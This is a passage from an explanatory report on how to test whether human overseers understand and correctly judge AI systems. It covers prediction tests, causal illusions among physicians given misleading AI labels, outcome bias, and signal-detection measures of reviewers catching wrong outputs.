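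Explanations raised accuracy in predicting the system from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The difficulty depended far more on how the researchers had written the follow-up than on the explanations.

| How the follow-up differed from the original question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
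| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| A language model wrote a new variant (three models) | 46–58% | 47–58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |

When the follow-up was nearly the same question, many people succeeded by predicting the same answer again. That fails when the follow-up reverses an assumption, and the explanation often didn't mention that assumption. The 36 per cent is worse than a coin flip, so people probably expected the wrong answer rather than guessing.

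An explanation can also mislead. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail leading people to abandon a correct prediction.

Many researchers now use language models in place of human participants because they are cheaper. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. Model predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time. Results from models are therefore weak evidence about human overseers, and they also conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped models predict other models' answers, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026)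 found no such benefit with five models. In the second study, models trained to explain themselves gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Longer outputs need a different scoring method because nobody can predict a summary word for word. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a measure for yes-or-no questions called simulation precision, which is the share of new cases in which the model's answer matches the one its explanation implies. If a model's explanation is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, a reader will expect the model to answer that starfish swim, and the explanation scores lower if the answer is different.

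*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to longer texts by splitting each explanation into separate points. Student annotators then checked how many of those points reappeared when the model handled a similar case. Between 81 and 89 per cent did for news summaries, but only 51 to 59 per cent did for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that small details can change medical advice completely. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if he adds that he takes a caffeine supplement, he may be told to stop taking it.

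These figures probably make the explanations look better than they are. The annotators checked points against texts without predicting anything, and the study didn't compare results with and without explanations. One explanation was that a summary should include the key event. Nearly every news summary does, so this explanation would score well even though readers would already expect it.

### Feeling that one understands

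People overrate their understanding of zippers and can openers, and three of these studies suggest that they may do the same with AI systems.

| Study | What people felt | What they could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Rated a combination of four explanation methods among the best | The combination brought no clear improvement |
| Baer and colleagues | 59% said they understood the AI with perfect heatmaps, 37% with the worst | 69.0% with perfect heatmaps, 52.5% with the worst |
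| Hong and Roth | Explanations raised confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 | Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% |

The 37 per cent is the most worrying figure for oversight, because that group predicted barely better than chance. The increase in confidence is harder to interpret, since some of it may come from considering a question a second time.

Self-ratings were somewhat useful in Baer and colleagues' experiment, but least useful for the people who most needed checking. Among participants with perfect heatmaps, the correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, they were mostly near zero. Even with perfect heatmaps, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among the 28 people who scored below 80 per cent. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, so it needs repeating.

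Studies that measure only people's own ratings can't show whether an explanation improved their understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained an AI system, with and without an AI-written commentary. The commentary raised their perceived understanding and perceived trust. They may have understood more, or their confidence may have risen much more than their accuracy, as it did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

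### Predicting from the wrong rule

A high prediction score does not prove that someone understands the AI's rule. Of the 23 people who did best with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Some of these 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, which may also have been true of people who learned to run the sugar factory. Others may have used a different rule that happened to work.

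Suppose the hospital's AI system picks patients with few earlier admissions, but Omar thinks it picks patients under 70. The hospital tests him on these 100 patients (the numbers are invented):

| | Few earlier admissions (picked) | Many earlier admissions (not picked) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 45 | 5 |
| 70 or over | 5 | 45 |

Omar predicts 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. If the hospital then opens a clinic for young people with chronic illnesses, who are admitted often, he will wrongly predict the system's decisions for almost all of these patients.

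A better test would expose Omar's mistake. The tester could describe a 60-year-old woman with one earlier admission whom the system picked, and ask Omar whether it would still pick her if she were 80. He would say no, but the system would pick her. Testing him on patients from the new clinic would also expose the mistake.

So counterfactual questions and unfamiliar cases are a good way to detect overseers' reliance on shallow rules, if the tester chooses them well. If four out of five changes leave the system's decision the same, someone who always answers "the same" will score 80 per cent. The tester should therefore include about as many changes that alter the decision as changes that don't. She also has to vary the factors that an overseer might misunderstand, because questions that changed only a patient's blood pressure would never reveal Omar's mistake about age.

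Overseers who can predict how the system responds to small changes in a case can't necessarily predict how it responds to large ones either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared follow-up cases with up to one, three and five changes to the original, and found that explanations helped predictors less as the number of changes grew. The predictors were language models, but a nurse who understands why the system picked one patient may likewise know little about how it treats very different patients.

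### Predicting a system that fails its objective

Ruth, unlike Omar, knows the system's actual rule, so she gets every question right, including the counterfactual ones and those about the new clinic. But the follow-up programme still raises readmissions by 2 percentage points, and the test doesn't measure whether she knows that.

Harder questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the tester marks Ruth's answers against the system's decisions, not against what happens to the patients afterwards. Changing a patient's age or history only gives her another decision to predict. Suppose the programme had lowered readmissions by 2 points instead, and the system had picked the same patients. The correct answers and Ruth's score would be the same, but the right verdict on the programme would be the opposite.

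The pneumonia model is a real example. If a tester asked how its prediction would change if an asthmatic patient did not have asthma, the correct answer would be that the predicted risk goes up. A doctor who knew that intensive care had been keeping asthmatic patients alive would get this right, but so would someone who thought asthma protects people from pneumonia and would send those patients home.

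Doshi-Velez and Kim designed the test to measure whether people understand a system, and deliberately ignored whether its outputs are correct. They also recognised that a system can pursue an incomplete objective, such as a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor could predict each of that system's recommendations without knowing how many patients will stop taking their pills.

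Baer and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate knowledge of the AI system from knowledge of the task, because their simulated AI was always right. They note that a real system may learn a spurious pattern, so an explanation can describe the system accurately but be wrong about the task. They suggest an experiment that varies these two kinds of accuracy separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an accurate explanation reveals it.

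Being able to predict a system can still help an overseer judge it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) links prediction tests to the wider aim of knowing when a model is likely to be correct. Ruth knows that the system favours patients with few earlier admissions and that such patients are less likely to return anyway. Together, these facts imply that the comparison between the two overall readmission rates is confounded. But she has to supply the second fact herself and connect it with the first. To find out whether she does, the hospital has to show her the readmission figures and ask what she concludes from them.

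## Testing what overseers conclude from outcome data

An overseer has followed 70 patients. Of the 50 who took a new drug, 40 recovered, as did 16 of the 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate was 80% in both groups, so these figures don't suggest that the drug helped, even though most patients who took it recovered.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 (a) | 10 (b) |
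| Did not take it | 16 (c) | 4 (d) |

Psychologists compare the two rates using **contingency**, or ΔP ("delta P"), which is the rate of an outcome with a treatment minus its rate without it. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, give the formula:

ΔP = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

For this drug, ΔP = 40/50 − 16/20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Patients who took it were no more likely to recover than those who didn't, though the overseer has seen 40 people recover after taking it.

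ΔP measures an association in observed data, so confounding can distort it. In the readmissions example, ΔP was −0.16 even though the programme did harm. The drug experiments below have no confounder because a computer determines who recovers. Comparing the two recovery rates therefore gives roughly the right answer, and participants' mistakes show how people read outcome data even without confounding.

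### Why a useless treatment can look effective

A **causal illusion** is the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated but often occur together. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* gives the example of a bogus medicine for a symptom that often goes away by itself.

According to *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, the illusion is stronger when people use the treatment more often and when patients recover more often. If a doctor gives a drug to 50 of 70 patients, and 80 per cent recover with or without it, she sees 40 recoveries after treatment. If she treats only 20 of them, and 20 per cent recover either way, she sees 4. ΔP is zero in both cases, but the first gives her ten times as many occasions to think that the drug worked.

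*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that people reliably recognise when something helps or harms, and are sensitive to how strong the effect is. Their consistent error is to see an effect when there is none.

Ng and colleagues tested whether people forget the untreated cases, using a fictional machine that has a light and gives electric shocks. In their first experiment, 119 people watched 32 trials. The light was on in three-quarters of the trials, and a shock followed three-quarters of the time whether it was on or off. Asked how many shocks they would expect in 100 trials, participants said 72 with the light on and 45 with it off. The correct answer was 75 for both, so they underestimated the shocks that came without the light, but they had also seen three times as many trials with the light on.

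In a second experiment with 239 people, the light was on half the time and shocks came half the time. This time participants' estimates were nearly right, at 53% and 47%. On average they still thought the light caused shocks, even though those two numbers were all they needed to conclude that it didn't.

The size of the illusion depended on the rating scale. Some participants used a scale from 0 ("no effect") to 100 ("definitely causes"), and others used one from −100 ("definitely prevents") to 100.

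| | Average rating, one-sided scale | Average rating, two-sided scale |
|---|---|---|
| Light and shocks both frequent (75%) | 57 | 39 |
| Light and shocks half the time (50%) | 43 | 17 |

The correct rating is zero throughout. On the one-sided scale, zero is at the end, which people are reluctant to mark, and negative errors can't offset positive ones. The illusion still appears on the two-sided scale, but it is smaller.

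### Physicians and a mistaken AI system

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave a task of this kind to physicians. They recruited people on an online survey platform who said that they worked as doctors, and analysed the answers of 223 of them, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The two groups had on average 13 and 11 years of experience, and general medicine was the most common specialty in both. The task went as follows:

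1. The physician imagines treating a rare disease with a drug that is still under development and whose effectiveness nobody has proved. The disease and the drug are both invented.
2. She sees 60 patients, one at a time. An AI system has labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly" sensitive.
3. She decides whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately learns whether the patient recovered.
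4. After the last patient, she rates how well the drug works for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately effective) to 100 (completely effective).

The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the difference (ΔP) was 0.5 and the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

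| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated far more of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and rated the drug as more effective for them. With the working drug, this did harm because the average physician treated about ten fewer patients in the "lowly sensitive" group, and treating those ten would have produced about five more recoveries.

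The ratings in the two experiments were also similar, at 69.5 and 67.6, although one drug worked and the other did nothing. Different physicians took part in each, and Vinas and colleagues don't test this comparison, but it suggests that the untreated patients had little influence on the ratings. The physicians may have rated the drug by how many treated patients recovered, which was 70 per cent in both experiments. If so, they made Omar's mistake with the readmissions table and judged the drug's effect by what happened to the patients who took it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because treated patients in the "lowly sensitive" group recovered just as often, and the physicians rated the drug at only about 50 for them.

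In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", although the labels carried no information. Neither this rating nor a physician's general attitude to AI had a significant effect on how closely the physician followed the labels. A hospital that looked for misled overseers by asking how much they trust the system would therefore probably miss many of them.

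### How advice shapes the evidence

The AI's labels could have influenced the ratings by two routes:

- label → who gets treated → which outcomes the physician sees → rating
- label → rating

The first route matters most for oversight because it affects even someone who reasons well from what she sees. With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so her only evidence of how that group did without the drug came from the other 3. If each of those three had a 20 per cent chance of recovery, there is about an even chance that none recovered, which would make the drug look better than it is. Some physicians probably treated all 30 and had no untreated patients for comparison.

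A physician who thinks a drug works has good reason to give it to every patient, but she would learn most about its effect by leaving about half of them untreated. Similarly, an overseer who follows accurate advice can lose the evidence she would have gained by not following it.

Following wrong advice can even produce data that seem to support it. With the useless drug, the average physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the other. Anyone judging by those counts would conclude the labels were right. But the recovery rates were the same, and the counts differed only because the physician had followed the labels and treated more patients in the first group. Unlike the predictions in the radiotherapy example, the labels didn't affect how patients fared, only which cases the physician saw.

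Physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated the drug higher for that group. The correlation was 0.40 for the working drug and 0.57 for the useless one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This fits the first route, but the influence could also run the other way, because a physician who comes to believe in a drug will prescribe it more.

*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) provides better evidence from an earlier pair of experiments with 99 internet users and 170 psychology students. The task was nearly the same, except that the instructions didn't attribute the labels to an AI. Participants had either a tight or an ample budget for the drug, though even the tight one was enough to treat everyone. Those with the tight budget treated fewer of the patients labelled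 less sensitive and rated the drug lower for them. In a statistical analysis, the smaller number of patients treated accounted for the lower ratings. Because participants got their budgets at random, this is fairly good evidence that treating fewer patients changes what people believe about a treatment.

The same experiments support the second route. When the drug worked and the budget was ample, participants treated both groups of patients at similar rates, so they had similar evidence about each. They still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, apparently because of the label.

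Lay people made the same mistake with labels that weren't attributed to an AI, so a label from a colleague or a printed guideline might mislead physicians just as much. Neither study compared AI labels with human ones or included a group without labels.

### What could the physicians have known?

Vinas and colleagues concede that their results can't fully distinguish bias from sensible deference to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and most doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been tested, so they may well have assumed it had.

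A rough calculation suggests that the physicians' belief in the labels was excusable. If the labels had been right, treated patients in the "highly sensitive" group should have recovered more often than treated patients in the other group. With the working drug, the average physician could compare about 27 treated patients in the first group with about 17 in the second. The two groups recovered at the same rate, but with so few patients the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. A physician who began by trusting the AI hadn't seen enough patients to rule out a moderate difference in sensitivity, and her two ratings differed by only about 18 points.

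The same excuse doesn't apply to the useless drug. The average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and 70 per cent of each group recovered. The margin of error on the difference is about 23 points, so the drug might have had a small benefit, but a rating of 68 is far higher than these results support. She also had no advice to defer to on this point, since the instructions described the drug as unproven.

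However, the rating scale started at zero, and Ng and colleagues showed that such scales inflate causal illusions, so the experiments probably exaggerate physicians' belief in the useless drug. Someone who marked the scale at random would give an average of 50, so the rating of 47.2 for the "lowly sensitive" group is weak evidence of that belief. The 20-point gap between the two groups is much better evidence that the labels influenced physicians, because they rated both groups on the same scale. But that influence was partly reasonable, which makes it easier to excuse than belief in a useless drug.

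### Invented patients and real ones

No patient could be harmed in these experiments, so the physicians may not have tried as hard as they would at work. They also could not use their medical knowledge. A doctor who knows that most colds clear up within a week can estimate the untreated recovery rate without seeing untreated patients. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* reports that such expectations change the strength of the illusion.

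But the task was easier than real work in other ways. It involved only one drug, and each result was immediate and unambiguous. Hospital patients often take several drugs and go home before anyone knows how they did. Real overseers therefore have more knowledge but worse data than the participants, and these experiments can't show which difference matters more.

The physicians also worked alone, without statistics, and had to remember 60 results. A hospital could give them both recovery rates on one page, which would probably help. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* reports that the way people receive the information makes a difference. But the page has to include the untreated patients, because a report that 70 per cent of treated patients recovered would reinforce the mistake. Colleagues who use the same AI system will help less, since they will have treated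 the same kinds of patients and will lack the same comparison.

It is also unclear how much explaining the method would add. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* found that telling people patients had been randomly assigned to treatment did not reduce the illusion. In other work, teaching the scientific method more generally gave some protection. The review *Illusions of causality* compares an experiment to a tape measure. People estimate lengths fairly well by eye but measure before buying a house, and an experiment provides the same kind of check on judgments about causes.

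Overseers can also underrate a treatment that works. *When Success Is Not Enough* reports that people seem to judge a treatment by the proportion of symptoms it removes. Suppose one patient's headaches fall from 90 days in 100 to 60, and another's fall from 40 to 10. Both patients have 30 fewer days with headaches, but the treatment looks weaker for the first because it removed only a third of his headaches, compared with three-quarters of the second patient's. An overseer who reasons this way will undervalue an AI system used on a ward with very ill patients.

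A hospital could test its own overseers with an improved version of the basic task, using one drug that helps, one that does nothing and one that harms, and a rating scale that covers both harm and benefit. The tester should also ask how many of 100 patients would recover with the drug and how many without it. An overseer who answers 70 to both but still calls the drug effective has remembered the evidence but failed to combine it. One who leaves almost no patients untreated has instead failed to seek a comparison.

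### After the AI system is switched off

Switching the AI system off for a month to see how the staff do without it may not give a hospital a sound comparison. Some older experiments suggest that the staff may not go back to judging as they did before.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people sort pictures of tissue samples made of dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was diseased, and half learned the reverse. Some participants received advice from an AI that was always wrong about samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, and correct about all the others. Participants could check every answer by looking at the picture.

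| | Errors on those samples in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 199 people: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment with 199 people: no AI at any point | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment with 197 people: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment with 197 people: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. They also tended to carry the mistake over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. Doing the task alone first did not protect them, as the last row shows. In the experiment with 197 people, about 81 per cent said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, so noticing errors wasn't enough to stop people copying them.

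In a later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22 per cent of its advice had been wrong, when the true figure was 17 per cent. They had a good idea of how often the AI was wrong, but still made errors on 29 per cent of the samples where it was wrong every time.

The phase without AI came straight after the phase with it and lasted only 25 or 40 samples, so nobody knows whether the effect would last even a few days. Participants also never learned how any patient fared, and knowing this might have corrected them. But if some of the effect does last, a month without the system won't show how staff would have performed if they had never used it. Some of the system's influence would remain during that month, so comparing it with a period of use would understate that influence. Staff who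 have never worked with the system would provide a better comparison.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Overseers often review a single case, especially after something has gone wrong. Unlike causal illusions, which come from a series of cases, **outcome bias** can arise from just one. It is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker could have known.

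*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this bias in five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other. Participants rated how good the decision was, knowing everything the physician had known.

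Participants rated decisions more favourably when the result was good, even though the reasons for and against were the same. Those who were asked said the result shouldn't affect their ratings, but it did. If 100 physicians made a decision with an 8% chance of a bad result, about 92 would look wise afterwards and 8 would look reckless.

Baron and Hershey's participants had all the facts, though. Someone who oversees an AI system often can't tell what its decision was based on, and a bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision. Suppose a good system loses 8 per cent of its patients and a bad one loses 16 per cent, and an overseer thinks she is equally likely to have either. After one death, the probability that she has the bad one rises from 50 to 67 per cent. After one survival, it falls only to 48 per cent. Twenty survivals in a row would bring it down to 14 per cent. She is right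 to become more suspicious after a death, but a single survival should change her view very little.

A hospital can test overseers for outcome bias by showing them the same AI decision with two different outcomes and comparing how they rate the decision. Each overseer should see only one outcome, because anyone who sees both will guess what the test is about.

### Where overseers have a comparison group

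Whether an overseer can avoid these mistakes depends partly on her job, because some jobs never show her what happens without the system's action.

| Setting | What the overseer can learn about cases without the action | Is there a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| An app shows a new feature to a random half of its users | Everything she knows about the other half | Yes |
| An AI system changes a program's code | How the old version does on the same tests | Yes, for whatever the tests cover |
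| A follow-up programme has places for only some patients | Whether the others returned to hospital | Only after allowing for differences such as illness |
| Doctors treat every patient for whom an alarm goes off | Nothing about such patients without treatment | No |
| A bank lends only to applicants with high scores | Nothing about whether the others would have repaid | No |

The bank's overseer can learn less from outcomes than the physicians in the experiments could. The physicians could withhold the drug from a few more patients and see what happened, and many in the "lowly sensitive" group did. The overseer can check whether borrowers repay, but her records will never show how many good customers the system turned away. If 95 per cent of borrowers repay, the system will look excellent, even if 95 per cent of the rejected applicants would have repaid too.

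Scarcity sometimes provides untreated cases for comparison. Vinas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people with a limited budget gave an ineffective treatment less often, saw more patients recover without it, and had a weaker illusion that it worked. But in the 2025 experiments, which added labels, participants with a tight budget mostly withheld the treatment from patients labelled less sensitive and kept treating the "highly sensitive" ones as if the budget were unlimited. When a hospital has more suitable patients than places, it can prevent this kind of selection by drawing lots among them. It still treats as many people, and the patients who miss out become a fair comparison group.

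When a system selects people by score, an overseer can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups are nearly alike. This would work for the follow-up programme, because the hospital learns which patients return whether or not they were enrolled. To make the same comparison, the bank would also have to lend to some applicants just below the cut-off and accept that some might not repay.

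## Testing whether overseers catch wrong outputs

Many overseers judge one output at a time rather than a whole programme, and their job is to reject wrong outputs. A tester can measure how well they do this by giving them a mix of outputs already known to be right or wrong and recording which ones each overseer rejects.

This kind of test works only where somebody knows the right answer, as when specialists settle beforehand whether a heart recording contains a murmur. Nobody can check the follow-up programme's picks this way, because whether a pick was wrong depends on how that patient would have done without the visits.

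### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Counting the errors an overseer catches isn't enough, because she could catch them all by rejecting every output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as deciding whether a faint sound is present. The theory separates **sensitivity**, how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from **response bias**, how readily she reports an error given the same evidence.

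Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and an overseer checks them all (the numbers are invented):

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 30 (hits) | 95 (false alarms) |
| Accepted | 20 (misses) | 855 |

Her hit rate is 30/50, or 0.60, and her false-alarm rate is 95/950, or 0.10.

The theory assumes that outputs look suspicious to the overseer to varying degrees, and that wrong outputs look more suspicious on average. She rejects any output whose suspiciousness exceeds some threshold. If suspiciousness follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, we can calculate from the two rates how far apart the curves are and where her threshold lies. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

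- d′ ("d prime") = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5
- criterion = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.5

A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones at all. A positive criterion means that she leans towards accepting. Here she is compared with two colleagues who check the same outputs:

| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | Criterion |
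|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first overseer | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A colleague who objects readily | 42 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| A colleague who rejects 30 per cent at random | 15 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 0 | 0.5 |

The colleague catches 12 more errors than the first overseer by objecting more readily, but is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the first overseer makes the right decision on 885 of the 1,000 outputs, while someone who accepted every output without looking would be right on 950.

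Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that organisations plant known errors among real outputs and measure how often reviewers catch them. This is a good idea if they also count false alarms. Planted errors should be fairly rare, because a reviewer who finds an error in every second case will probably become more ready to object than she is in her normal work. Keeping them rare makes the test slow, since it takes many errors to get a precise result. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is still about 14 percentage points.

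Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, for which the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a system recommends 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female ones. Under one standard, an output is unfair if changing only the applicant's gender would change it. Under another, the gap between the two rates is unfair, and no single output can be marked right or wrong. A tester who uses one standard will judge an overseer who uses the other to be poor at telling fair outputs from unfair ones.

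### When oversight adds errors

Only 30 of the first overseer's 125 rejections, or 24 per cent, are justified. Whether she reduces the number of errors depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose that each wrong output she rejects is replaced by a right one, and each right output by a wrong one. The 20 errors she missed remain and she adds 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115. If she still caught 30 errors, she would have to wrongly reject fewer than 30 of the 950 right outputs, or about 3.2 per cent, to reduce the total.

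Objecting less would not be enough, because she would then catch fewer errors as well. With a d′ of 1.5, she would have to bring false alarms below about 1.3 per cent, where she would catch only a quarter of the errors. Her best threshold would leave about 47 errors instead of 50. To catch 60 per cent of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, she would need a d′ of about 2.1, so she would have to get better at recognising errors.

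A needless rejection often does less harm than this. If it only sends the case to a colleague who usually gets it right, it mainly takes extra time. The first overseer reduces the number of errors as long as fewer than about a third of her 95 needless rejections end in a wrong result.

She would also be far more useful with a worse system. If 400 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and her two rates stayed the same, she would correct 240 errors and introduce 60, leaving 220. Even if every needless rejection leads to an error, she corrects more errors than she introduces when the system is wrong more than about one time in seven.

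The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. According to the summary of its findings in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), adding an AI improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but adding people made results worse where the AI alone did better. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations often introduce AI to overcome human weaknesses and then appoint the same humans to oversee it.

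An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues from such evidence that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, those who correct its errors are likely to worsen its performance. One of the essay's four authors has investments in OpenAI and another runs an AI health company, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The authors concede that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases. The argument also has a gap, because a system that is consistently better today may not stay so, and organisations want overseers partly in case it fails.

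### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether users notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. They asked 48 people to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

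The instructions said that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 1 of the first 10 was wrong, then 4 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10, and all of the last 10. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Nobody learned during the experiment whether an answer was correct.

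Because there were only two possible answers, rejecting a right recommendation always produced a wrong answer, as in the worst case above. In the first block, 81 per cent of participants' final answers were correct, whereas copying the AI would have given 90 per cent. The AI made only one mistake in that block, so participants must have rejected at least 9 per cent of its correct recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and 58 per cent of final answers were correct, so participants accepted 42 per cent of the recommendations.

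The group that answered first did no better overall than the other group, and did worse in the last block, with 52 per cent correct against 65 per cent. Its first answers show what people could do alone, and they were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so growing tiredness or harder recordings can't explain much of the decline. Many participants must have had the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

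Giving it up wasn't necessarily foolish. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time alone, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and thinks her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right in about 86 per cent of cases. If she wrongly defers to it for this reason, her mistake is in her beliefs about the AI rather than in her understanding of the heart.

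How often the overseer disagrees with the AI is a clue that something has changed. They would disagree on about 2 recordings in 10 if both were as accurate as she believes, but they disagree on 8 in 10 once the AI is always wrong. Yet only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability unprompted, and only 37.5 per cent reported one when asked directly. Participants who had recorded their own answers were no better at noticing the decline.

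But when a physician disagrees with the AI more often, either of them may have got worse, and without feedback she can't easily tell which. These participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell across the blocks, although their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt their own judgement.

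Whether oversight succeeded depends on what the participants are compared with. From the second block onwards, they did better than the AI alone, so by that standard their oversight worked. But they also did worse with the AI than people did without it, so patients would have been better off without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues propose both standards, and a hospital should decide which one to use before it runs a test.

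The experiment was small, and real systems rarely fail this fast or this completely. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so the results might differ for a system whose reliability goes up and down. The researchers can't say how much of the final block's results came from the mismatched pictures and how much from the false recommendations.

### Teachers who had the right answer in front of them

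In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task that required no expertise. They showed the teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a checklist indicating which of its five parts were correct. The fair mark was 8 when four parts were correct and 2 when only one was, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm, then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

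The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were, on average, from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Mark on the exercise | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an algorithm had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, region and subject, though the raw averages differ by only about 14 per cent. They found no significant difference for lenient marks, where the estimate is much less precise, but a combined analysis confirmed that the algorithm label mattered more for harsh marks.

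The larger failure does not depend on AI. With the answer in front of them, teachers on average ended up well over a point from the fair mark even when they believed a colleague had set the original mark. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier chest X-ray experiment in which wrong advice also misled physicians, whether it seemed to come from an AI or from a radiologist. An organisation that compares overseers' performance with a perfect score will therefore blame AI for errors that overseers would also have copied from other people.

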